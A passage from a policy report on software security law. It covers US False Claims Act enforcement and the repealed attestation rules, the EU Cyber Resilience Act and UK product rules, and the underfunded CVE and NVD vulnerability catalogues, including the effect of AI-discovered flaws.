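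Only Illumina's settlement, among these, concerns the security of a product. The others concern the contractors' own systems, where a broken promise is easier to identify because the contract lists the controls a company must have.

The sums are also small. Cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 financial year came to more than $52 million, three times the previous year's total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was less than 1% of all recoveries under the Act, which reached a record $6.8 billion according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that the department relies mainly on whistleblowers and rarely takes these cases to court. A vendor's risk therefore depends largely on whether an employee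 comes forward.

Most importantly, the Act punishes false claims, and selling insecure software is not in itself a false claim, so a vendor that promises little about security faces little risk of liability. The attestation form would have recorded a standard promise for thousands of products, though phrases such as "to the best of my knowledge" would have made it harder to prove that a vendor knew the promise was false. Since M-26-05, a vendor's liability depends more on what each agency writes into its contracts. Any money recovered goes to the government and the whistleblower, so the hospital would get nothing.

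### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA also asked vendors to improve voluntarily. It launched the Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, and more than 250 had signed by early 2025. Each promised to show progress on seven goals within a year:

- Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication.
- Reduce default passwords.
- Reduce one or more entire classes of vulnerability, such as SQL injection.
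- Get more customers to install patches.
- Publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports.
- Publish accurate and timely CVE entries.
- Give customers better evidence of intrusions.

Several of these goals concern the product itself, as Dempsey recommends, and outsiders can check some of them, for example by seeing whether a device has a default password. But the pledge is not legally binding, and companies that miss its goals face no penalty. Signatories chose their own measures and reported their own results, so it is impossible to measure the pledge's total effect or compare companies fairly. The signatories may also have been companies that already planned to improve. The two CISA officials most closely associated with the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the agency in April 2025.

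The pledge had no legal force, though it set some goals that customers could check. The attestation carried the threat of prosecution but mostly covered conduct that customers couldn't see.

### The case for fewer federal rules

Vought called the attestation rules "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they put compliance ahead of "genuine security investments". The charge that they were unproven is fair. The Biden administration planned to count waivers, extensions and products that fell short of the requirements. Those figures would have shown how many vendors complied, but not whether compliance reduced vulnerabilities.

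The burden is harder to judge, and M-26-05 gives no figures. CISA estimated that each response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including time to gather the information. That seems low for a large company, whose chief executive would want evidence from every development team before signing a statement that could lead to prosecution. Following the practices also costs money, which is hardest on small vendors.

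Many vendors must also satisfy other federal rules. Cloud services need a separate authorisation through the FedRAMP programme. Defence contractors must follow NIST's rules for sensitive information, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) now requires some of them to pass independent assessments. These programmes have different purposes, but a company may have to document the same login controls and monitoring for each.

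Vought also objected that the old policy neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing their own requirements. A flaw in air traffic control software can do more harm than one in a program for booking meeting rooms, yet agencies had to collect the same form for both. M-22-18 did let agencies demand more for critical products, so it was less rigid than this criticism suggests.

Leaving the decision to each agency may not reduce the burden, however. In 2021 the White House noted that security requirements in contracts varied between agencies, and argued that common terms would make compliance simpler for vendors. Under M-22-18, a vendor could prepare one attestation for all its products and send it to every agency. If agencies now write their own questionnaires, the vendor will have to answer each one separately. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*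 (2026) describes the change as a move from uniform to agency-specific requirements, with an uncertain practical effect. Agencies with skilled staff could write better questions than those on the form, but agencies without them may ask very little.

The White House's March 2026 national cyber strategy takes a similar view, calling for "common sense regulation" and promising to streamline cybersecurity rules and reduce compliance costs.

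### Who influenced the rules

Industry influenced the wording of the attestation form. An early draft required vendors to notify "all impacted agencies" if they stopped following the practices. An industry coalition objected that vendors often don't know which agencies use their products, and CISA limited the duty to agencies that had received the form, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The change was sensible, but it also reduced what vendors had to do.

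The evidence about other changes is weaker. Federal News Network reported that CISA added the phrases about good faith and the signer's knowledge, and that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, applauded the revisions. The group's approval doesn't prove that it brought them about. It also welcomed the option of an independent assessment, which had been in M-22-18 since 2022.

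Software companies had good access to the Biden White House. In spring 2024, BSA hosted a meeting between its members and the officials working on software liability, a few weeks after those officials met with legal experts. Chinmayi Sharma, who attended the experts' meeting, told The Record that so much contact with industry risked regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Trey Herr thought the White House was too willing to defer to companies on operational questions. These are informed opinions, but they don't show that industry stopped a particular rule.

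It is also unclear whether lobbying led to the repeal of the attestation rules. Vought's complaint about compliance resembles BSA's objection to liability, but the Trump team had promised to reverse its predecessor's regulations and may have needed no persuasion. Federal lobbying disclosures help little because companies must report what they spend and which issues they raise, but not which side they take.

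The change of president doesn't explain everything either. CMMC began under Trump in 2020, became a final rule under Biden in October 2024 and continued after Trump's return. The False Claims Act programme began under Biden and has grown since. Attestations depended on memos that a budget director could cancel, and the Biden administration took almost three years to produce an attestation form and ordered central checks only in its last week. If it had adopted a FAR clause in 2023, the requirement would have been harder to remove. The survival of CMMC, a formal rule, is consistent with this, but Trump also had more reason to keep a programme that began in his first term.

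Congress could make purchasing standards permanent, but no single committee is responsible for software security. In the House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee oversees CISA, the Oversight Committee handles federal purchasing, the Judiciary Committee covers liability law, and the Energy and Commerce Committee covers consumer products. A broad bill might need the approval of all four. In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended a dedicated cybersecurity committee in each chamber, but Congress has not created them. This division probably slows legislation, but it can't fully explain the delay, because the government adopted most of the Commission's recommendations under the same committee system.

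Since Mythos Preview appeared, BSA has concentrated on access to AI models. Its *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* recommends a voluntary process for giving trusted defenders early access to powerful new models, as Project Glasswing did. This would give vendors more time to repair their products, but the proposal doesn't require them to do so.

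## Mandatory product security law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates software vendors directly instead of relying on governments' power as buyers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a product must meet security requirements before a vendor can sell it in the EU, whoever the customer is. American and British vendors that sell there must comply. Like US federal purchasing rules, the Act could benefit a vendor's customers outside the EU.

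### Which products the Act covers

The Act applies to hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, including baby monitors, phone apps, operating systems and the hospital's file-transfer program. It also covers free apps if their vendors make money in another way, for example by requiring users to provide personal data.

The Act covers a cloud service only if a product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the product's vendor is responsible for the service's design. An example is the server that lets people control their heating from a phone. The Act usually does not cover software that customers use entirely online. Larger providers of such services come under NIS2 instead, which regulates how they protect their own systems. The hospital's vendor might therefore avoid the Act by running its program purely as an online service, although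 the service would still count as a product under the revised Product Liability Directive.

Medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment are exempt from the Act because they have their own cybersecurity rules. A 2025 regulation also excluded most motorcycles and similar light vehicles. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) points out that, as a result, a GPS tracker designed and sold only for motorcycles falls under neither the Act nor any compulsory vehicle security approval, while one sold for cars probably falls under the Act.

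Volunteers who publish open-source code without making money from it have no duties under the Act, but a company that builds their code into a product is responsible for the whole product, as it would be under most US liability proposals. If a vendor finds a flaw in FFmpeg while developing a video app, it must tell FFmpeg's maintainers, fix the flaw in its own app and share any code it wrote for the fix.

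The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support a project over the long term, and exempts them from fines. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if they take part in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

### What vendors must do

The Act lists 13 properties that products must have where their risks call for them. For example, a product must:

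- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the vendor puts it on the market;
- have secure default settings;
- install security updates automatically where appropriate, unless the user opts out;
- give attackers as few ways in as possible.

Eight more requirements cover how vendors handle vulnerabilities. Vendors must keep a list of the product's components, test its security regularly, repair vulnerabilities "without delay", generally provide security updates free of charge and publish details of the flaws they have fixed. The US attestation form, by comparison, required only a policy or process for dealing with flaws.

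Much of what these rules require in practice depends on the vendor's own risk assessment. The vendor considers how people will use the product, what needs protecting and for how long, then decides which of the 13 properties apply and justifies any omission in writing. Some flexibility is necessary because the same rules cover toys and operating systems. A factory device, for example, may need an outdated communication standard to work with other equipment. But, as with the US guidance that Dempsey criticised, a vendor that underestimates its risks can justify weak protection. Under the Act, at least, authorities can demand the assessment and reject it.

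Vendors must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products that people keep for longer, such as routers and operating systems, need longer support. A vendor may limit security updates to the newest version if customers can upgrade to it for free and without buying new equipment.

Buyers must be able to see, before they pay, the month and year when support ends. This gives them one reliable way to compare products. They still won't know how many flaws the vendor has found but not yet fixed, and the vendor doesn't have to publish its list of components.

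### Who checks compliance

Most vendors assess their own products, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU. The rules are stricter for products that could do more damage if attackers took them over:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | File-transfer programs, most apps | The vendor |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers | The vendor, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
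| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs several operating systems on one machine | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body; the Commission may require an EU security certificate |

Operating systems and browsers, where Mythos Preview found many serious flaws, are only in class I. Their vendors can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. If no suitable standard exists, they need an outside assessor.

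The need for standards is easy to overlook. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus, prepared a security monitoring product for the Act. The product is in class I, and the paper sets out a plan for self-assessment without mentioning that this depends on standards. The Commission requested 41 standards, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027, so the last are due only six weeks before the Act applies in full. If the standards bodies are late, the Commission can write its own specifications.

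National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They can inspect a vendor's internal documents, order the vendor to correct a product, and have the product withdrawn or recalled. They also carry out joint checks on particular types of product, sometimes buying the products under a false identity.

The highest fines are €15m or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A vendor with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €25m, a sixth of what the Solarium Commission's draft would have allowed victims to recover from a company of that size. Victims receive none of the money from fines, but authorities can impose them before anyone has suffered an attack. How well fines deter vendors depends on how often authorities catch offenders. If the same vendor saw a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine, it would expect to lose €1.25m, which may be less than the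 cost of complying.

### From proposal to first reports

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 12 March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the text |
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for outside assessment bodies apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Vendors must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
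| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties apply |
| 11 December 2030 | Deadline for the Commission's first review of the Act |

The EU has since added detail to the Act without changing the main dates. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions a new regulation on when authorities may delay passing on a report. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on the Act's scope. Medam notes that this guidance isn't legally binding.

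A vendor files one report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team in the country where the vendor makes most of its decisions about product security. That team forwards it to other countries where the product is available. If the vendor picks the wrong country, its report may be invalid. According to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), there was no official guidance at launch on how to determine where a company makes these decisions. The article suggests that the location will often be an engineering site rather than the head office.

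The first version of the platform works only in English, and vendors must type each report into a web form because their own systems can't send reports automatically. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that voluntary reporting will come in a later phase.

There is little public evidence yet of how well reporting works. In a study of vehicle-related products that includes searches from October 2026, Medam found no case that had clearly triggered the duty to report. These products are a small part of the market, and the duty was only about a month old at the time. The Commission's report on the platform is due by September 2028.

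### A vendor ships a flaw that its AI tool found

Suppose the hospital's vendor runs an AI model on a new version of its file-transfer program. The model finds a flaw that would let an outsider read patients' files, and the vendor's engineers confirm it. Fixing it would delay the release by two months, so the vendor records the flaw and ships the new version anyway.

If this happens on 1 March 2027, the release does not break the Act. As Sistany explains, the vendor doesn't yet have to repair the flaw, and it has nothing to report until attackers use it. Then, at 9 a.m. on 1 June, the vendor learns that a gang has exploited the flaw to steal files from a clinic. It must now do the following:

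- By 9 a.m. on 2 June, it sends an early warning.
- By 9 a.m. on 4 June, it sends a fuller notification that describes the flaw and the attack in general terms and explains what users can do.
- It also informs affected customers, for which the Act sets no fixed number of hours.
- If a patch or workaround becomes available on 20 June, it sends a final report by 4 July.

The 14-day deadline for the final report runs from the day a fix is available, so a vendor that never produced a fix would never owe the report, although the national team could ask for updates. The reporting rules alone therefore don't require a vendor to produce a fix. Authorities also can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

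The vendor would have more duties if it released the program a year later:

| Question | Release in March 2027 | Release in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| May it ship with the flaw? | Yes | No, if the flaw is exploitable in practice |
| Must it record the flaw? | No | Yes |
| Must it repair the flaw? | No | Yes, without delay |
| Must it tell the authorities before an attack? | No | No |
| Must it report an attack that uses the flaw? | Yes | Yes |

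In 2028 the vendor might argue that the flaw isn't exploitable, meaning that attackers couldn't use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". AI weakens this argument by making difficult attacks more practical. If a public model could write a working exploit overnight, the vendor could hardly claim that the attack would take too much skill.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act bans placing a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, separately from the vulnerability-handling duties that apply from December 2027. Sistany describes those duties as procedural, meaning that vendors must have a process for handling flaws but don't have to fix any particular flaw before a release. This understates the Act because it leaves out the ban. The ban will be harder to enforce, since before an attack the authorities would learn of a flaw only if they inspected the vendor's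 records or somebody told them. A vendor that chose not to scan for flaws might break the duty to carry out "effective and regular tests".

The version released in 2027 could stay outside these rules permanently. The rules apply to products already on the market only if the vendor substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027, and a security patch usually doesn't count as a substantial modification. For physical products, Medam explains, the date applies to each unit rather than each model. The Act's repair duty could therefore cover a router that the vendor first supplied on 12 December 2027 but not an identical one supplied two days earlier. The reporting duty covers both routers because it applies to products already on the market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

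The European Parliament and Council tied reporting to active exploitation because they wanted authorities to have an overview of the vulnerabilities that attackers were using. They expressly excluded flaws found through good-faith testing, so the vendor would not have to report what its own AI scan found. A broader duty would have drawbacks, because a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers and thousands of AI findings could make urgent reports harder to spot. But under the current rule, a warning can come only after someone has been attacked, in this case the clinic.

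### Mayoral-Vilches's four premises

The Commission published its proposal ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Act therefore rests on four unstated premises about a world in which people find flaws slowly, and that AI strains one of them and breaks the other three:

| Premise | What AI does to it, according to Mayoral-Vilches |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | Strained: vendors will have too many flaws to fix, but can still comply by setting sensible priorities |
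| A vendor can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale | Broken: an AI agent can cheaply find a new flaw a week later |
| Exploitation is a distinct event that people can detect | Broken: automated attacks become constant or leave little trace |
| Vendors can repair flaws before attackers use them | Broken: attackers now need hours, while updates follow a schedule |

Mayoral-Vilches illustrates the second premise with an internet-connected camera that passes its assessment. Soon afterwards, an AI agent finds a serious flaw. The camera needs a new assessment only if it is substantially modified, and it hasn't changed, so it keeps its CE mark, which may now give buyers false confidence. Searches by AI for such flaws are cheap. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws at about $152 per task.

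This criticism of the assessment is fair, but the vendor's duties continue afterwards. Throughout the support period, the vendor must test the camera regularly, update its risk assessment as appropriate and fix new flaws. If it has reason to believe that the camera no longer meets the requirements, it must correct the problem immediately or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall the product. The tests must also be "effective", a standard that could become more demanding as tools improve. By 2028, a regulator might reasonably decide that a test without AI was no longer effective.

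Article 57 of the Act lets authorities act against a product that complies with the Act but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk, and even have it recalled. Mayoral-Vilches therefore goes too far in writing that the Act has no mechanism that takes attackers' growing abilities into account. But authorities must investigate each product and show a danger to people's safety, essential services or another public interest, so they couldn't use this power quickly against thousands of products.

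The CE mark's main value for security is that the vendor must keep looking for flaws and repairing them. It was never a guarantee that a product had no hidden flaws. AI makes finding and repairing flaws more urgent, but the vendor's obligation still has a purpose. The objection that AI makes this obligation meaningless is much stronger once the support period ends, when a product such as a camera may still be in use but nobody has to repair it.

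The evidence that the third premise no longer holds is weak so far. Mayoral-Vilches expects attackers to probe every connected product constantly, which would make reports of exploitation uninformative. But probing alone doesn't trigger a report, because a vendor must report only when it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw without permission. And, as Garrity's figures showed, attackers had used few of the flaws that AI helped to find. The more serious possibility is that AI-run attacks will be hard to notice, in which case vendors would report too little even if they were honest.

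Mayoral-Vilches has a better case on the fourth premise. In a 2024 experiment, an AI agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. This suggests that publishing a flaw can help attackers before operators have installed the patch, so even a vendor that repairs flaws "without delay" may be too late. However, the argument relies on the Zero Day Clock's median of zero days, which exaggerates the trend. Continuous testing can also help vendors find flaws first.

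Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with the EU's own vulnerability database and found a similar trend. But 1,628 of the 1,632 records also appear in the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so, as Mayoral-Vilches concedes, this isn't independent confirmation. Mayoral-Vilches also doubts whether vendors can set sensible priorities at all, because the usual risk scores didn't identify the flaws in these data that attackers exploited fastest. The data include only exploited flaws, though, so they can't show whether the scores help to separate these from the many more that attackers never use.

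The paper recommends continuous AI-run defence as the remedy, which Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, sells. It reports that the company's product reduced an AI attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests of the remedy, but it doesn't make the legal argument wrong.

The paper also makes testable predictions. One is that AI agents will compromise large numbers of compliant products, and that the first review will then face public disputes over one-off assessments. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that this prediction will have failed if such attacks are widespread and the assessments still seem adequate.

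### The United Kingdom's narrower rules

The UK has binding security rules for consumer devices but only voluntary ones for most other software. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 applies to products such as smart televisions, cameras and toys. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device, publish a contact for vulnerability reports, and state how long they will provide security support.

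The password rule is the kind of simple product rule that Dempsey wants in US law, and anyone with two devices can check it. The fines can be higher than the EU's, at up to £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue. But the rules don't require manufacturers to fix the flaws they find, and they set no minimum support period, so a manufacturer could state a period of one month and still comply. They exclude most laptops and desktop computers, as well as business software such as the hospital's program.

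The UK government published the Software Security Code of Practice for business software in May 2025. Its 14 principles cover secure development, protection of the systems used to build software, maintenance and communication with customers. For example, vendors should release security updates promptly and give customers at least a year's notice before ending support. Like CISA's Secure by Design pledge, the Code is voluntary and carries no penalties, though customers with enough bargaining power can write it into their contracts.

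The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerns operators and their service providers more than software products. It would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which, according to Mondaq, already require operators of critical services to have policies for handling vulnerabilities and to report significant incidents. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would extend the regulations to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It would also require a first report of serious incidents within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026.

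The Bill would also let regulators designate certain suppliers as critical, possibly including some software vendors. This is meant to protect the services that depend on those suppliers, but the Bill sets no general security standard for software on sale.

If the file-transfer vendor sold a hospital in Manchester a program it knew was flawed, it would not break the device rules, and the Code is not legally binding. If it also sold the program in the EU after December 2027, it would have to fix the flaw for customers there, and British customers would probably receive the same patch.

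### Why the EU could legislate

The EU and the United States began considering mandatory rules at about the same time. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended software liability in March 2020, and EU governments called for security requirements for connected devices that December. The European Parliament approved the Cyber Resilience Act in March 2024 by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions, while Congress never voted on a comparable law.

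The EU was able to pass the Cyber Resilience Act partly because it could present the law as a way to simplify business. The Act's legal basis is Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows common rules for the single market. The European Parliament and Council warned of a "legislative patchwork" if countries and sectors kept making separate rules. Under the Act, member states can't add their own security requirements for the sale of products it covers, so vendors face one demanding set of rules instead of up to 27 different ones. Few US states had passed security laws for products, so Congress had less to offer vendors in return for accepting a federal law.

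The EU also had the CE mark, standards bodies, testing organisations and national authorities that could remove unsafe products from sale, and the Cyber Resilience Act extended this existing system to software. Congress would have had to create a regulator for software or give an existing agency new powers and staff.

The EU also dealt with regulation and compensation in separate laws. The American debate centred on liability, which would have required Congress to decide who could sue, for what losses and up to what amount. The Act avoids most of these questions because authorities enforce it. The EU revised its liability rules in a directive of the same date.

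Concessions probably reduced opposition as well. Most vendors can assess themselves, volunteers are exempt, small companies get some relief and everyone had three years to prepare. But these concessions made the Act less strict and slower to take effect.

EU legislation can also survive an election more easily than a US executive order. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, after the old one had approved the Act but before it became law. According to the Council of the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the only step left in Parliament that September was to correct the text approved in March. In the US, by contrast, a new budget director ended the attestation rules with a memo.

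These explanations fit the history, but a single comparison can't show which mattered most. The British case suggests political will matters too. A UK government with a majority can usually pass its bills far more easily than a US president can, yet the UK chose narrow rules for devices and a voluntary code for business software.

### What the wait cost

Most duties under the Act apply more than five years after the Commission proposed it, because the EU took about 27 months to pass the law and gave vendors another three years to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 20 months before the end of that period, so vendors did not yet have a duty under the Act to repair the flaws that AI was finding.

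The effects of the delay will last beyond December 2027 because the Act exempts products already on the market by then. A router that reaches the market in November 2027 and stays in use for seven years could go unpatched until late 2034, twelve years after the Act was proposed. The harm from the delay is hard to estimate because some vendors will have improved their products early to prepare for the Act.

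Vendors needed some of this time. Clone Systems began preparing in October 2025 with six engineers. Koutidis and colleagues found that most of the gaps were in documentation. The protection existed, but nobody had approved the policy or recorded the evidence. Clone Systems is a security company, and other small manufacturers may have more to change in the products themselves. Koutidis and colleagues also cite ENISA research that found low awareness of the Act among small manufacturers.

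The EU could still have required vendors to repair serious, confirmed flaws from September 2026, when reporting began. A vendor can repair a flaw it has already confirmed without harmonised standards or outside assessors, which take years to set up. Instead, for 15 months, the Act requires a vendor to tell the authorities within 24 hours that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, but doesn't require it to fix the flaw.

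## The public catalogues of vulnerabilities and their funding

A patch protects only the operators who know they need it. Many find out from two free catalogues that the US government funds, either directly or through a security product they buy. These are the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which supplements each CVE entry with details that security tools use. Both have come close to failing because a contract had not been signed, and the NVD is still behind on adding those details.

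### How a flaw gets an identifier

An identifier such as CVE-2017-0144 contains a year and a serial number. It lets a vendor, a hospital and a scanning-tool maker know they mean the same flaw. More than 530 organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, are authorised to assign identifiers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They include vendors, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies. Each has a defined scope, which for a vendor is usually its own products. An authority of last resort handles flaws that no other authority covers.

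Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* describes the "roots" that recruit and supervise the numbering authorities. CISA and MITRE were the only top-level roots until ENISA joined them on 3 December 2026. MITRE runs the CVE program under a contract with CISA, the program's only federal sponsor.

A vendor with the authority to assign catalogue numbers to flaws in its own products largely controls when a flaw gets a number and how much detail the entry includes. A new pilot would give selected AI companies similar authority over flaws their models find.

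### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

NIST runs the NVD, which copies each new CVE entry within about an hour. A contractor's analysts then "enrich" the entry by adding a severity score, the type of weakness, links to public references, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives the fullest account of this work and how it broke down.

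The product list takes the most time. NIST alone maintains the dictionary of product names, and even large vendors struggle to follow its format, so analysts often have to redo what vendors send. Outsiders can propose new names only by email. CISA began producing its own product lists in May 2024 but stopped that December, partly because they took so long.

Severity scores are less precise than they look. Three of the inspector general's specialists scored a sample of flaws, with two independently rating each flaw. The two chose the same set of ratings for only 8 of 69 flaws. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check every score. Operators probably lose less when NIST skips a score than when it skips a product list, because most numbering authorities now supply scores themselves.

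### What a scanner misses

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example runs version 4.2 of its file-transfer program. Its scanning tool keeps an inventory of the hospital's software and compares it with the database. If an entry lists versions 4.0 to 4.3 as affected, the tool raises an alert. A tool that relies on public data alone can fail in several ways:

| What is wrong with the record | What happens at the hospital |
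|---|---|
| No identifier yet | The tool has nothing to look for, even if a patch exists |
| No product list | The tool can't match the flaw to the program and raises no alert |
| Wrong versions listed | The tool misses the flaw or raises a false alarm |
| No severity score | The tool raises an alert, but a rule such as "patch anything above 9 this week" skips it |

The missing product list is especially dangerous because the hospital's report looks the same as it would if the program were safe, while an attacker can still read the plain-English description.

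Late CVE identifiers are also a problem. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that some take weeks or months to appear. For example, Doyle reports in *CISA Adds WordPress Core Flaw CVE-2026-119977 to KEV Catalog* that the developers of WordPress, the website software, released a fix in late October without a CVE identifier. CISA later added the flaw to its KEV catalogue.

Operators can buy better data from commercial suppliers or have their own staff investigate each flaw. A large bank can afford either more easily than a small hospital can.

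### How the database fell behind

The NVD's analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when the contract for their work lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had reserved the contract for a small business, but in January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor, making the contractor ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

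At the same time, the NVD ran short of money. CISA had contributed nearly $3.8m in the 2023 financial year, about half of the database's funding, but did not renew the payment for 2024. That implies total funding of roughly $7.6m a year, less than Illumina paid to settle a single false-claims case. The official in charge of the NVD was unwilling to request more, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra money only after enrichment had been stalled for more than a month.

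NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The backlog was about 13,000 entries at the start of June, so NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline. It never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else would have processed only 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000.

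NIST was also late with urgent entries. The inspector general examined 226 flaws from the KEV catalogue and found that NIST had failed to enrich 34% of them within one weekday. The inspector general chose that deadline itself, but it is reasonable for flaws that federal agencies had two weeks to fix.

CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, but NIST declined to use CISA's data until March 2025 because NIST's system could not show where the data came from. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, which cost NIST about $200,000.

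In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST moved every backlogged entry published before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). That left about 29,000 entries with no date for enrichment.

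NIST now gives priority to new entries that concern a flaw attackers are exploiting, software the federal government uses, or "critical software" as President Biden's 2021 order defines it, according to IT Pro. It still lists the rest, but as lowest priority, and anyone can email to ask NIST to enrich one. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

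This is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But the criteria favour the federal government's own software. A flaw in a specialised program that only private hospitals use might meet none of them until criminals had exploited it.

### One sponsor, one year at a time

In April 2025, MITRE warned that federal funding for the CVE list was about to run out. CISA extended the contract within hours, a day before it was due to expire. The extension reportedly lasted 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. A CISA official later blamed the delay on a broad internal review of contracts and said operations had continued without disruption. MITRE still operates the list.

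Economists would call both catalogues public goods. One hospital's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others, and nobody loses access by refusing to pay. Foreign governments, software vendors and companies that sell scanning tools all benefit, but each can leave others to pay. The US government has paid for the catalogues, and an article by the CVE board member Tod Beardsley (runZero, 2026) describes CISA's funding as year to year.

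The law does little to protect either catalogue. The inspector general found that NIST has authority to operate the NVD but that no statute specifies how it should do so or what results it should produce. NIST's lawyers objected that several laws oblige it to do this kind of work, including one that requires severity ratings for flaws in open-source software. But they conceded that no single statute explicitly mandates the database. So when CISA withdrew its $3.8m, nobody had a clear legal duty to replace it.

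More money would not have solved everything. NIST had 19 months' notice that it needed a new contractor, and the NVD had no strategic plan when the inspector general asked for one. The CVE list has run for more than 26 years without a lapse, although its funding is equally precarious. Annual funding with no basis in law makes a catalogue depend on the competence and priorities of a few officials, and it has worked when those officials were attentive.

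### How much of the growth comes from AI

The CVE catalogue gained 48,171 new entries in 2025. In 2026 it had gained more than 67,000 by 18 September, according to SC Media (2026), which also cites a CVEForecast.org forecast of about 96,000 for the full year. In May, the inspector general had projected only that the year's total would pass 60,000.

AI explains little of the longer trend, because most of the growth came before AI models could find serious flaws in large numbers. NIST says that submissions increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025, but it seems to have confused an increase with a ratio. The 48,171 entries in 2025 were 263% of the roughly 18,300 in 2020, so the increase was about 163%. CISA (2025) attributes the growth to the network of numbering authorities, which then had more than 460 members. An organisation that joins can publish entries for flaws that might never have received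 a number before, so the total can rise even if software is no less secure.

AI is a better explanation for the acceleration during 2026. Submissions in the first quarter were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. If 2025's entries were spread evenly over the year, about 16,000 arrived in the first quarter of 2026, or 180 a day. The other 51,000 would then have arrived at about 300 a day between April and mid-September, the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

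The timing suggests that AI contributed to the 2026 increase, but the network of numbering authorities also grew, by about 70 members between September 2025 and August 2026. Garrity's count of flaws that AI helped to find was 1,061 by the end of June, less than 2% of the 67,000. That is surely too low, because finders don't have to say whether they used AI. The public data support only a rough range for AI's share of the increase, from a few per cent to most of it.

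NIST's lawyers also complained that the inspector general had ignored how the backlog coincided with an AI-driven surge in entries. This is a weak defence, because the backlog began when a contract lapsed, more than two years before Mythos Preview. The surge has, however, made the backlog much harder to clear.

### CISA's "Quality Era"

On 23 September 2026 CISA published a framework for moving the CVE programme from what it calls a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". The framework covers governance, participation, technical systems and the content of the records. It suggests measures of success for each, such as system uptime, the number of active numbering authorities and the percentage of records that meet defined quality criteria.

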